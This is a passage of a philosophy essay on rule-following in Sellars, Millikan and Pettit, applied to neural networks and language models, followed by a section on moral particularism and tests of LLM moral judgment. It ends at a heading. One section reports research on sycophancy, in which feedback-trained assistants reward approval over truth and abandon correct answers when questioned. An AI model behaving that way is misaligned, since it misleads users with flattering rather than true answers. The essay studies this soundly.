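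Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, calls such behavior pattern-governed and argues that trainers can do what natural selection did for the bees. Parents believe children ought to respond to red things with "This is red", so they encourage and correct a child until the child does. "Children ought to call red things red" is a rule about how things ought to be, and a child can be subject to it without understanding it. Parents follow a rule about what to do, such as "Parents ought to correct a child who calls a lemon red", which they have to understand to obey. Sellars writes that trainees "conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's".

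A child who calls a lemon red has therefore made a mistake, even if the child doesn't yet know what a mistake is. Sellars compares this to sorrow for a bereaved friend. Nobody can decide to feel sorrow, so feeling it isn't an action, but it can still be right or wrong.

Adults still engage in pattern-governed behavior. In another of Sellars's examples, Jones passes straight from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". Smith reasons that anyone entitled to say the first is entitled to say the second, and then says it. Sellars holds that only Jones is inferring one statement from the other, while Smith is reasoning about what one may say. Adults can do both. Children learn to talk about words as well as things, and eventually to criticize other speakers and themselves. They can then follow the rules that they previously only conformed to.

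Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains the moves between sentences, and between sentences and the world, that are supposed to give words their meanings. Sellars's account also starts with trainers who already have the rule, so it explains how parents pass a rule to children but not how anyone first came to have one. Kripke's skeptic can still ask what the parents meant by "red".

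### The hoverfly's rule

Ruth Millikan's account needs no trainers. The males of many hoverfly species wait in one spot and dash after anything that might be a passing female. They don't fly at the target but turn to intercept it. Females are all about the same size, so a male first sees one at about the same distance, 0.7 meters. They also fly at a fairly constant speed, about 8 meters a second, and males accelerate at a constant rate. Given these facts, geometry determines how far the male has to turn:

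$$\text{turn} = \theta - \frac{\omega}{10} \pm 180$$

Here $\theta$ is the image's distance from the center of the retina, in degrees, and $\omega$ is the image's speed, in degrees per second. For a target whose image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, the turn is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130 degrees, so the male turns 130 degrees to the other side.

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, takes this rule from the biologists Collett and Land. The fly almost certainly contains no statement of the formula. But males that turned in accordance with it caught females and had offspring, which explains why males today have the mechanism. Conforming to the rule is therefore the mechanism's purpose, just as the heart's purpose is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise. A blind male still has this purpose, although he can't fulfill it.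 If a gust of wind turns a male in the right direction, he conforms to the rule only by accident.

Suppose that no female's image has ever moved clockwise across a male's view at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Then a different rule, which Millikan calls the quoverfly rule, fits every successful flight in history as well as the expected rule does, just as quus fits every past case of addition. Under the quoverfly rule, the male turns according to the formula unless the image is moving at one of those speeds, in which case he stays where he is.

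Millikan replies that fitting the past flights is not enough, because the rule also has to explain why they succeeded. The quoverfly rule's exception adds nothing to that explanation. Similarly, a coat keeps its owner warm because it is lined with fur, not because it is lined with fur in winter. The reply holds even if all hoverflies have a blind spot for images at those speeds. Every male would then be disposed to behave exactly as the quoverfly rule requires, but sitting still never helped an ancestor reproduce, so a male who sits still has failed to do what his mechanism is for. On an account based on dispositions, this would not count as a failure.

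The reply assumes that the exception really is an addition to a simpler rule, not just a feature of our description. Millikan admits this, and says that defending ordinary assumptions about nature is a separate task. Someone who rejected David Lewis's claim that some properties are more natural than others would probably reject this assumption too.

Male hoverflies chase anything of about the right apparent size, including pebbles and distant birds, but only the chases that ended with a female left descendants. Millikan concludes that the further purpose of the chases is to catch females, and that turning by the formula is the means. A purpose can go unfulfilled most of the time, as with sperm, which exist to reach an egg but rarely do.

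People aren't born with rules for words like "plus", so the account also has to cover learning. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will avoid the taste of soap. Natural selection favored a general mechanism for avoiding the taste of whatever was eaten before an illness, and together with the rat's experience this mechanism gives the rat a new purpose, avoiding soap. The rat has this purpose even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, and even if an infection caused the illness. Similarly, a circus poodle riding a bicycle uses abilities that helped its ancestors get food. Millikan argues that meaning addition by "plus" is a purpose that people derive from general learning abilities and arithmetic lessons.

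Millikan leaves it to psychologists to say what those abilities are, so the account is much less complete for people than for hoverflies. A skeptic can accept everything about the flies and still ask what in human learning favors plus over quus. However, the account does explain how there can be a standard that neither a creature's own dispositions nor its community's opinions determine. In jackstraws, a player has to lift one straw without moving the others. If another straw moves, the player has failed, whatever everyone at the table says, and Millikan thinks false statements fail in the same way.

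### Whether gradient descent selects

Gradient descent repeatedly shifts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors. This resembles natural selection in some ways. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) call training a form of artificial selection, because weights that reduce errors are more likely to be retained. But training adjusts a single set of weights, whereas natural selection works on populations whose members reproduce.

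This difference matters less than it seems. A rat's aversion to soap has no offspring either, but Millikan gives it a purpose by deriving it from a mechanism that natural selection favored. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, quotes the philosopher Justin Garson's complaint that this is a cumbersome way to readmit what the theory first excluded. In Nicholas Shea's more direct theory, learning from feedback is one of three processes that can give a system functions, alongside natural selection and contributing to the system's own survival. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this list to the training of language models.

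A harder problem is that rules that agree on all the training examples earn the same score. Suppose the invented quus network, which has detectors for numbers of 57 or more, is trained only on sums that contain no number above 50. The detectors output zero on all these sums, and slightly changing their weights changes no answer, so the training program has nothing to correct. If such detectors happened to be among the random starting weights, training on errors alone would leave them in place.

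Millikan's account still implies that this network is failing at addition, not succeeding at quus, when it answers 5 to 68 + 57. The training program retained the weights that add because they gave the right answers, while the detectors, like the hoverfly's blind spot, contributed nothing. The training history therefore provides a standard by which the answer is a mistake, which inspecting the weights could not do. It doesn't help anyone predict the mistake, though, since the network will answer 5 whatever its training was for.

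It is less clear whether a network that has memorized its training sums is supposed to add. The training program kept each stored answer because it was right for one sum, so each answer has its own purpose, and no part of the network has the purpose of adding. Manir and Rupa's network had a perfect training score both when it had mostly memorized and when it could add, so to say what training selected for at each stage, we have to know which mechanisms produced the answers. We therefore need something like Davies's idea of a shared mechanism before we can use Millikan's account to conclude that a network is supposed to add.

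Training can also favor one rule over another when neither makes errors. Nanda and colleagues penalized large weights as well as wrong answers during training, which helped the rotation mechanism replace the stored answers. But penalizing large weights doesn't necessarily favor the right rule, and could equally favor a simple shortcut, such as identifying pictures of horses by a line of text in them.

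### What language models are selected for

Language models first learn to predict the next word in ordinary text, which suggests that their inner states are for keeping track of words. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies Millikan's theory to the lists of numbers that encode words and concludes that these lists represent facts about the contexts in which the words appear. On this view, the list for "grapefruit" represents which words tend to appear near it, not fruit.

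Developers then train many models on human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The training program then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this training connects a model's states to the world, because people judge answers partly by whether they are true.

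Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that the model only borrows this connection from the people who rate its answers. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that such training directs a model's representations toward what people believe. Borrowing does not by itself rule out the connection, since someone who knows about Napoleon only from books also depends on other people. But it affects which rule the training selects for.

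Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true and one false answer. They choose the true answer 900 times and the false one 100 times, because it sounds more confident. The rule "give the true answer" fits 900 of the choices, while "give the answer that raters will prefer" fits all 1,000. Hoverflies don't face this problem, because a male can't have offspring with a pebble, however much it looks like a female, so chasing pebbles never helped the mechanism to spread. But a language model earns as much reward for a falsehood that convinces the rater as for a truth. So by Millikan's own reasoning, feedback selects for approval over truth wherever the two conflict. These numbers are invented, but Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view to a correct one.

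On another approach, the standard comes from how people use a model. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever its training rewarded. Each part's function is whatever it contributes to answering them, even if no engineer knows what that is. Similarly, Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater. The tiny mineral plates that formed in the concrete had the function of resisting cracking, although the Romans knew nothing about them.

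On this view, a convincing falsehood is an error even if raters rewarded it, and most engineers would call it one. The view also fits the way researchers explain networks. If a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained model, researchers would explain its answers in the same way, although it had never been trained. But a standard that depends on use changes with the user. A novelist might use the same weights to invent plausible lies for a character, and then a true answer could be the mistake. This is acceptable for a tool, whose purpose can change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which started out as a wallpaper cleaner. However, a purpose that each user supplies doesn't give the model a standard of its own.

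### Pettit's three steps

Pettit wants to explain how one comes to have a standard of one's own. He imagines creatures that are like us but don't yet follow rules, and asks how ordinary practices might lead them to do so. He gives them a tendency to respond to patterns, along with two practices that psychologists and anthropologists find throughout our species, acting together and teaching.

The first step is sensitization to a pattern, which the pigeon that pecks at triangular doors already has. Something in its brain must represent the doors as alike. Pettit calls this a representation in the pigeon, meaning that it helps cause what the pigeon does. He distinguishes it from a representation for an agent, which the agent can consult to think about the property as well as the things that have it. If we trained the pigeon to squawk "troor" at triangular doors, we could learn from the squawk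 that a door was triangular, but the pigeon would learn nothing from it, because it has beliefs about doors but none about triangles in general.

Acting together makes the second step necessary. Suppose the creatures hunt an animal they call a tigroo. To propose a hunt when no tigroo is in sight, one of them has to think about that kind of animal and assume that its partner can too. Very young children do something like this when they build a tower together and protest if a partner stops adding blocks. But nothing so far gives the creatures a reason to think they might be wrong. If they disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo, they may simply give up the hunt. Each has only its own sense of which animals are alike, so whatever strikes it as a tigroo counts as one.

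Teaching changes this, because a teacher and a learner assume that there is one pattern for both of them to recognize. When they disagree about an animal, they conclude that at least one of them has made a mistake and look for a cause, such as being too far away or color-blind. If the cause isn't obvious, they can ask others, and the one who is alone in an opinion will usually give way. Pettit stresses that they do this because someone who is alone in seeing something is more likely to have a poor view of it, and not just to reach agreement. Each can now treat its own first impression as a possible mistake and try to get the answer right, which is what following a rule requires.

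None of them needs a definition. Pettit compares them to friends who know a route across the mountains but couldn't draw it on a map. At each landmark they can tell which way to go next, and if one takes a wrong turn, the others object.

People also don't have to think about the rule each time they follow it. Under what Pettit calls standby control, a person judges by habit but is ready to take over, like the cowboy riding behind the cattle. Someone may mistake a pepper for a tomato out of habit, but biting into it will make them look again. Standby control is possible only for someone who can also judge deliberately, because otherwise they couldn't take over.

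William Child (2024) gives a real example of such control without a formula in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*. He came across the phrase "Cometh the hour, cometh the caring people of Chicago" and knew at once that it was wrong, but couldn't say why. Later he worked out that "cometh" is singular and "people" is plural. He had been following the rule all along, because he treated some uses as correct and others as incorrect.

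Pettit's account may be circular, an objection he attributes to Alexander Miller. Creatures that set out together to find tigroos and nothing else may already seem to be following a rule. It is also unclear which pattern they share. Pettit says a thing has a basic property, such as being red, if it would look that way to competent observers when nothing hinders them. Kripke's skeptic will ask which conditions count as hindrances, just as critics asked Jared Warren which conditions are normal for adding. The account is more convincing about what following a rule adds to tracking one, which is the part that matters most for machines.

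### A model trained on human feedback

The three accounts describe the same language model differently. Suppose a company tells its raters to reward honesty, and they do so as well as they can. By Sellars's standard, the model's honest answers are pattern-governed, because people who hold the rule have shaped them. A confident falsehood that a rater missed is still incorrect, since it breaks the rule the trainers had in mind. For Millikan, the rule depends on what actually earned the reward, and if confident falsehoods earned it too, honesty is at best part of the rule. So the trainers' intentions and the effects of their choices can set different standards for one model, and when they do, engineers have a reason to change the training.

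Sellars's account fits the training on feedback better than it fits the earlier training on text. Most of the people who wrote that text were not trying to teach a machine anything, so nobody was shaping the model's responses by a rule, as parents shape a child's.

On Sellars's account, models lack the later stage, at which trainees criticize themselves. But models do produce criticism of their own answers, and some companies train them to do so using written principles. Whether this matches what the child achieves depends on what the criticism does, which Pettit's steps describe more precisely.

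A language model has certainly taken the first step, since it contains representations of patterns such as grammatical number. It also seems to have taken at least part of the second, since it can discuss honesty in general, compare two definitions of it, and suggest looking through a document for dishonest passages. If a representation for an agent is one the agent can use to reason about a property, it is hard to deny that a model has something of the kind. But the representation it uses to talk about honesty may not be the one that controls its answers. Qwen3-32B, for example, must have reached most of its correct sums without using the addition steps it wrote out.

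The third step is mostly missing from the training itself. When a rater rejects an answer, the program adjusts the weights, and the model has no chance to check whether the rater was wrong. The pigeon that gets no food is in the same position. When raters disagree with one another, engineers may carry out the step Pettit describes by checking whether some raters were careless or lacked the facts, but this happens among people, outside the training.

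A finished model can do more in conversation, because it can respond to an objection by checking its work. To test whether a model gives way in order to agree or in order to be right, researchers can object to some of its correct answers as well as its wrong ones, and see whether it gives way equally often. Sharma and colleagues found that the assistants of 2023 often abandoned correct answers when a user merely questioned them. Those assistants were not treating disagreement as evidence that somebody had made a mistake. A model that rechecked its work, kept its correct answers and withdrew the wrong ones would behave much more like Pettit's learners.

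Researchers could test for standby control in a similar way, by giving a model a long task in which one intermediate result is absurd, without asking it to look for errors. If the model stops and goes back, and does so across many kinds of task, something in it is monitoring the results. The adding networks discussed earlier have no mechanism that could do this.

### Machines outside a human practice

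Some philosophers would say that no such test could show that a machine follows a rule. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when people talk with language models, only the people judge whether an answer is correct and bear responsibility for relying on it. In Fenoglio's view, more capable models would not change this, because it depends on having a position in a practice, where one can be challenged, be sanctioned, or lose the right to make a claim. Child similarly says that a parrot or machine that produces "998, 1000, 1002" without any idea that 1004 would be wrong after 1000 conforms to the rule "add 2" but doesn't follow it.

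A network that adds by rotation tracks the rule for addition, so machines can do more than conform to rules. If Millikan is right, even a standard of correctness doesn't require a practice. A male hoverfly with a blind spot falls short of such a standard even though hoverflies don't criticize each other.

In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of simple agents that started with seven signals and no language. Each agent could see only its own state but needed information about its partner's, so they had to develop a code. The environment also echoed each agent's signals back to it. The agents developed a circuit that detected when the echo differed from the signal they had meant to send. The researchers supplied the echo and the reward, but they didn't teach the agents the code or tell them to compare the two signals.

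These agents can register that something went wrong by a standard that is partly their own, which Child's parrot cannot do. But the standard covers only transmission. If an agent chose the wrong signal for its state, the echo would still match and the circuit would not detect the mistake. The agents also have no way to disagree about what a signal is for, so they don't reach Pettit's third step.

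No result of this kind would affect Fenoglio's argument, because he holds that no behavior can establish a position in a practice. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position. If they could, the obstacle lies partly in how people treat machines, not only in what machines are. A research group could decide that it must answer a model's objections, and could withdraw this privilege if too many objections proved mistaken.

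Giving a machine that status would not be enough by itself. In Pettit's account, both parties to a disagreement look for the error, and each is prepared to find that the error is its own. A navigator whose compass reading conflicts with the map also looks for the error, but the compass follows no rule. People already recheck their own work when a language model gives a different answer. For the model to be a party in the same sense, it would have to recheck its answers because they might be wrong, not because a user seemed displeased.

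## Learning normative distinctions from cases

A parent may tell a child that it was cruel to laugh at a boy for falling over, and another day that it was kind to let a tired friend have the last seat. After enough of these lessons, most children can tell kind from cruel in new situations, though their parents could not have given them a definition. The distinction between kind and cruel is normative, meaning that it separates what is correct, right or permitted from what is not. Sums and verb endings can also be correct or incorrect, but someone can write down the rules for those. Nobody has managed this for kindness, and some philosophers think there is no rule to write down. If they are right, it is unclear what the child has learned from the cases, or whether a machine could learn it.

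### Kindness without a code

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes a kind person as having a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, "a sort of perceptual capacity". A kind person acts for a reason, namely that the situation calls for it, which distinguishes kindness from the blind instinct of a lioness defending her cubs. But kind people don't need the concept of kindness, and may simply see an action as the thing to do.

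This sensitivity has to cover more than other people's feelings. Suppose a boy who came second in a school race will cry unless the teacher gives him the prize. Giving it to him would spare his feelings, but the girl who won has a right to it. McDowell assumes that a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct, so a kind teacher must also see that the girl's right is what matters here. Because any situation may combine considerations of feelings, rights, danger and much else, McDowell concludes that the virtues are one complex sensitivity.

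McDowell denies that anyone could turn this sensitivity into a code. He thinks that however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would in some cases seem wrong even to the person who wrote them. He offers little argument for this beyond Aristotle's remark that generalizations about conduct hold only for the most part. Sukristiono (2025) points out in *Debunking Moral Generalism* that by a code McDowell means a set of exceptionless principles from which verdicts can be deduced. His argument might not rule out a looser principle, such as "breaking a promise counts against an action".

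McDowell thinks people expect a moral code because they assume that anyone who judges consistently must be applying a principle. He replies with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2 and who writes 1004 after 1000. Having a formula did not ensure that the pupil continued as others would. Even in arithmetic, people agree partly because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. McDowell argues that if arithmetic relies on this shared sense, judgments of kindness are not arbitrary just because they rely on it more obviously. Two friends may disagree about whether a frank remark was cruel until one of them can only say, "Don't you see?" She may still be right, and a better description of the remark may persuade her friend.

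In McDowell's account of learning, pupils are told what to do in a few cases, with some talk about why, and then manage new cases without help. He finds this remarkable, but thinks it would be no less remarkable if the pupils had to guess a universal formula that their teacher could not state. He prefers to say that the teaching changes which similarities they are sensitive to, against a background of shared human nature and ways of living.

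But a learner can acquire a pattern without guessing a formula. Nanda and colleagues' network started with random weights and learned to add by rotation only through a long series of small corrections. Its sensitivities changed, as McDowell says a pupil's do, and came to fit an exact rule. McDowell's account of teaching is therefore compatible with a rule that fits all kind actions.

### The shapelessness thesis

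Shapelessness is the thesis that the things falling under a normative term share no pattern that can be described in non-normative terms. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, quotes a cautious version from a later article by McDowell, according to which we could describe each action on a list of cruel actions in non-moral terms, however long the list, and still there may be no way to group exactly those actions together using such terms.

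Attempts to state a moral principle's exceptions in non-evaluative terms tend to miss some of them. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, illustrate this with enjoyment. The fact that people would enjoy something is usually a reason to help them do it, but not if what they enjoy is cruelty. We could restrict the principle to non-sadistic enjoyment, but some people enjoy watching others come to harm without feeling any malice, and others enjoy pointless destruction. The only short way to exclude all such cases is to require that the enjoyment be innocuous or morally permissible, and those are evaluative terms.

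Tsu (2020) gives similar examples in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*. Lying doesn't matter morally in a game of bluffing, while the color of your shoelaces does matter if you have promised your girlfriend to wear yellow ones. Since almost any feature could become relevant in this way, Tsu argues that no finite set of rules could cover them all. But a finite set of rules can cover infinitely many cases. "Keep your promises" covers shoelaces of every color, just as the rule for addition covers every sum. Tsu adds that someone committed to keeping promises may be too tired to notice the shoelaces, but the rule can still cover a case that the person overlooks.

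Shapelessness has a modest and a strong version. On the modest version, no finite combination of the descriptive concepts we have picks out all and only the cruel actions. On the strong version, no finite descriptive condition could do so, even in a vocabulary nobody has invented yet. Cullity and Holton define shapelessness in the modest way, and remark that it is hard to see what good argument there could be for the strong one.

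Modest shapelessness is probably common outside morality. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but purpose is not a concept in physics, so physics provides no basis for grouping them together. *Shapelessness in context* argues that, insofar as the thesis is plausible, it also holds for many non-evaluative terms. If so, the shapelessness of "cruel" shows little about morality in particular. McDowell and David Wiggins also used shapelessness to argue that words like "cruel", which describe and evaluate at once, can't be separated into descriptive and evaluative parts. Simon Kirchin examined that argument in a book and found it inconclusive, according to the review *Thick Evaluation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

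### The argument from finite learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, which first appeared in 2000. They start from the way moral judgments respond to descriptive information. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that this was wrong. Then we learn that it saved a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we go back to our original judgment. Their main argument, which Tsu discusses at length, can be put in four steps:

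1. People learn moral words from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply these words correctly to new cases.
3. Only a pattern in the descriptive features of the cases could explain this.
4. Therefore the actions that a moral word applies to share a descriptive pattern.

The pattern among right actions may be very complicated, and nobody has to be able to state it. It may also be disjunctive, meaning that every right action has feature A, B or C, but they don't all share any one feature.

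The first premise is hard to deny, although McDowell would add that pupils bring a great deal to the cases. Tsu mentions experiments that might cast doubt on the second premise by suggesting that people's moral judgments are an incoherent set of dispositions, but does not rely on them. The argument requires only a fair amount of agreement about ordinary cases, which people do seem to have.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, which in its usual form denies that moral judgment depends on principles. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he accepts for the sake of argument that we learn moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must be similar in a way that only a believer in principles can accept. *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*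 criticizes Dancy for relying on a successful moral education without explaining what it involves.

Dancy and Tsu suggest that learners may pick up a prototype instead of a common feature. That fits Rosch and Mervis's finding that people recognize typical members of a category faster than atypical ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that a prototype is just a disjunctive pattern. Tsu objects that a prototype is a combination of features that only the most typical members have in full, and that a disjunction can't explain why some members are more typical than others.

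This objection fails, as a simple example shows. Suppose an action counts as cruel if it has at least three of five features: it causes pain, it is deliberate, the victim is weaker, the victim has not agreed to it, and the agent enjoys it. No one feature belongs to every cruel action. But there are

$$\binom{5}{3} = 10$$

ways to choose three features from five, so the condition is equivalent to ten descriptions joined by "or". It also allows for typicality, because an action with all five features is a better example than one with three. Real prototypes give some features more weight than others, but a weighted total with a threshold is still a descriptive condition. Prototypes do away with the common feature, not with the pattern.

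Finding the right condition is much harder. A nurse who vaccinates a struggling toddler isn't being cruel, even though the act has four of the five features: it is deliberate, it causes pain, and the toddler is weaker and has not agreed to it.

Tsu's other replies also leave room for a pattern. One draws on John Horty's work on defaults, which are generalizations that hold unless something defeats them. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you infer that Tweety flies, but you withdraw the inference when you hear that Tweety is a penguin. Moral competence may likewise consist in knowing defaults, such as "breaking a promise is wrong", and recognizing what defeats them. But if a finite learner can recognize the defeaters in new cases, the third premise applies to the defeaters too. Another reply, from Jay Garfield, is that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it, so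 somebody should have stated it by now. Faces are a counterexample, since people learn to recognize them but can rarely describe them.

McDowell would reply that the shape comes from us. Tsu illustrates this with a grown man who dresses in colorful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see this as filial piety. An outsider could watch the dance many times and notice everything the performances have in common without understanding why anyone would call it pious. To understand that, the outsider would have to share more of the community's way of life.

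This explains well why moral patterns are invisible from outside, but it doesn't show that they are absent. If members of a community agree about new cases, something about the cases, together with something about the members, produces the agreement. A psychologist could investigate the condition "would strike people like these as pious". This pattern is strange because it describes the observers as well as the actions. McDowell could object that only competent observers count and that "competent" is itself normative, but people's actual verdicts would still have a pattern.

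Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that shapelessness would make our use of moral words arbitrary, since words apply to things because of how the things are. Tsu replies that people apply the word "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. Both have the property of being jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu considers such a disjunction trivial. Listing the members of a class does not identify a pattern, because anyone could list all past right actions, and the list would not help them classify the next one. Freeborn's condition for neural networks, that stating the pattern must take less space than listing the cases, distinguishes a pattern from a list. A learner with a finite memory who can handle an open-ended range of new cases must have something shorter than a list.

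The third premise is therefore plausible when it concerns people's verdicts. It implies that the actions people call cruel share a pattern. The fourth step is about the actions that really are cruel, so it also requires the assumption that people's verdicts are correct. Even then, the pattern might be useless in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* distinguishes principles that explain why actions are right from principles that ordinary people ought to use in deciding what to do. A condition with a million clauses could be of the first kind but hardly of the second.

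### Churchland's moral prototypes

The philosopher Paul Churchland argues in *Rules* that people learn moral categories the way neural networks learn to recognize faces, by gradual changes in the strength of many connections. On his account, experience builds prototypes of categories such as theft, kindness and betrayal, and the brain interprets each new situation as a version of the prototype it fits best.

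Churchland's case against rules is partly anecdotal. An adult chimpanzee may scold a juvenile for stealing food from an infant, and may give the food back, although chimpanzees can't state a rule. Churchland's Aunt Betty lost all use of language after a stroke, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. A congressman who wanted the Ten Commandments displayed in public could name only three of them on television. These examples are evidence that moral behavior doesn't depend on explicit criteria, but a rule could still describe what Aunt Betty was doing. She had also had decades of conversation about fairness before her stroke.

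In another of Churchland's examples, a schoolgirl sees Johnny trying to take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael. She immediately sees this as theft and scolds him. But perhaps Michael had stolen the banana from Johnny that morning, and Johnny was taking it back.

The example also illustrates the main objection to the theory, that a prototype explains a verdict without justifying it. The girl judged the scene to be theft because it was close to her prototype of theft, but she was wrong, because the banana belonged to Johnny. A child raised among bigots will also acquire prototypes and will judge by them just as quickly. Churchland can reply that further experience corrects bad prototypes, but the child's experience of what others punish and praise will do so only if those others are not bigots.

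Andy Clark, who shares much of Churchland's view of the brain, thinks people need rules to settle disputes together. In an example that Tsu discusses, Muslim parents want their daughter excused from school activities that would bring her physically close to boys, and the head teacher wants to let the girl decide. Clark says each side has to state its principles before they can make progress. Tsu replies that they could tell stories or point to particular facts instead. Either way, they are offering each other reasons, and someone's nearness to a prototype is not a reason the other side has to accept.

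### Principles that nobody consults

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue, in "Morphological Rationalism and the Psychology of Moral Judgment" (2007), that principles can shape moral judgment without being represented. They were responding to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who held that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and find their reasons afterwards. On Horgan and Timmons's view, a principle can be built into the lasting structure of a mind, as information is built into the weights of a network, and can guide a person's judgments without the person ever thinking of it, even unconsciously. Someone who instantly condemns a broken promise may therefore be judging by a principle about promises, and the reason they give later may be the real one.

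Churchland's evidence doesn't count against this proposal, since Aunt Betty could have had principles of this kind after she lost her language. But we could credit almost any consistent behavior to a hidden principle. If a man condemns broken promises in ninety cases out of a hundred, we can say he has a principle about promises, a principle with exceptions, or a store of remembered cases.

Martin Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge offer a way to tell these apart. If one mechanism handles all the man's judgments about promises, then altering it should change them all without affecting his judgments about theft. If he relies on remembered cases, altering one memory should affect only his judgments about cases that resemble it. Nobody can yet run this experiment precisely on a person's moral judgments, but researchers can run it on a network. Horgan and Timmons's proposal would then be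 a testable claim about a particular system.

A built-in principle is open to the same complaint as a prototype, because a principle of favoring one's own race could be built in just as firmly. But a principle does at least give the person something to defend. Once a principle such as "breaking a promise is wrong unless it prevents serious harm" has been identified, someone can ask whether it is a good one.

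### Networks trained on moral cases

Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn to make moral judgments without principles. Marcello Guarini tested the idea in "Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases" (2006). He trained a small network on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing another to die, each with a motive or a consequence. In one case Jack kills Jill in self-defense, and in another the killer does it for money. Guarini labeled each case acceptable or unacceptable and gave the network no principles. The trained network classified most new cases as he would have.

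Guarini concluded that some classification is possible without consulting principles, but he argued that principles best explain reclassification. People sometimes notice that they have judged two similar cases differently, look for a relevant difference, fail to find one, and change a verdict. His network could not compare its own verdicts or determine whether a difference between two cases was relevant.

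The experiment is weaker evidence about shapelessness because its cases were built from a small stock of phrases. The possible cases were few enough to list, so a finite description of the acceptable ones had to exist. Including the phrase "in self-defense" also gives the network much of the moral judgment, because someone has already decided that the killing was a defense and not a pretext.

Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, was a much larger attempt. They trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments about everyday situations. People who checked its answers to new questions accepted 92.1 percent of them, compared with 52.3 percent for GPT-3, a general language model of the time that had no special training for the task. Some subtle changes to a situation changed Delphi's answer. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear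 to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

Members of the public soon found phrases that misled Delphi. Delphi approved of genocide if it "makes everybody happy", apparently because cheerful words tended to go with approval in its training examples. If so, those words were a shortcut feature, like the line of text in the horse photographs. In 2022, Kathleen Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi, despite some inconsistencies, tended to reflect the moral views of the demographic groups that had supplied its labels. In a fuller account published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, its makers say that Delphi predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States, has limited awareness of other cultures and is prone to social biases.

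### Changing details that should not matter

The genocide example suggests a general test, changing something morally irrelevant to see whether the verdict changes. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder did this in "Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making" (2025). In their first study, which used 22 dilemmas, several language models favored inaction over action more strongly than 285 people did. Their second study, with 474 people, also varied the wording so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Unlike people, most of the models leaned toward "no" under either wording, so they could give opposite advice about the same dilemma.

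The researchers also found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. They traced the biases to the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot by comparing versions of a model with and without it. The models dated from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg reported in 2025 that some models reversed their choice between two options when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". No moral theory makes the label relevant, so a model that responds to it isn't tracking any moral distinction in those cases, even if its explanation sounds sensible.

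Consistency isn't enough, though, because a model that calls every action wrong is perfectly consistent. In 2025, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen gave seven models more than 10,000 everyday disputes from Reddit and asked who was to blame. Each model was fairly consistent when asked again, but their answers often differed from one model to another. If these disputes have right answers, at least some of the models must have been consistently wrong. A useful test therefore has to include changes to a case that should alter the verdict as well as changes that shouldn't.

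Choosing the changes takes moral judgment. Tsu points out that even the day of the week can matter, if Tuesday is the day of the funeral of a friend who died saving your life. Dancy is suspicious of the demand for consistency itself. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, quotes a passage in which Dancy describes people who make a plainly unjust decision because they made a similar one before, when they should have looked harder at the case in front of them. This is a good reason not to treat two cases as alike just because they look alike, but it doesn't excuse a model that labels the same case differently at different times.

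In "A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models" (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a related distinction between moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. To tell the two apart, they propose testing models on unusual cases that superficially resemble familiar ones. In one example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This may raise some concerns, but incest isn't one of them, and a model that brings it up is probably reacting to the combination of family members and reproduction.

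### What a successful moral classifier would show

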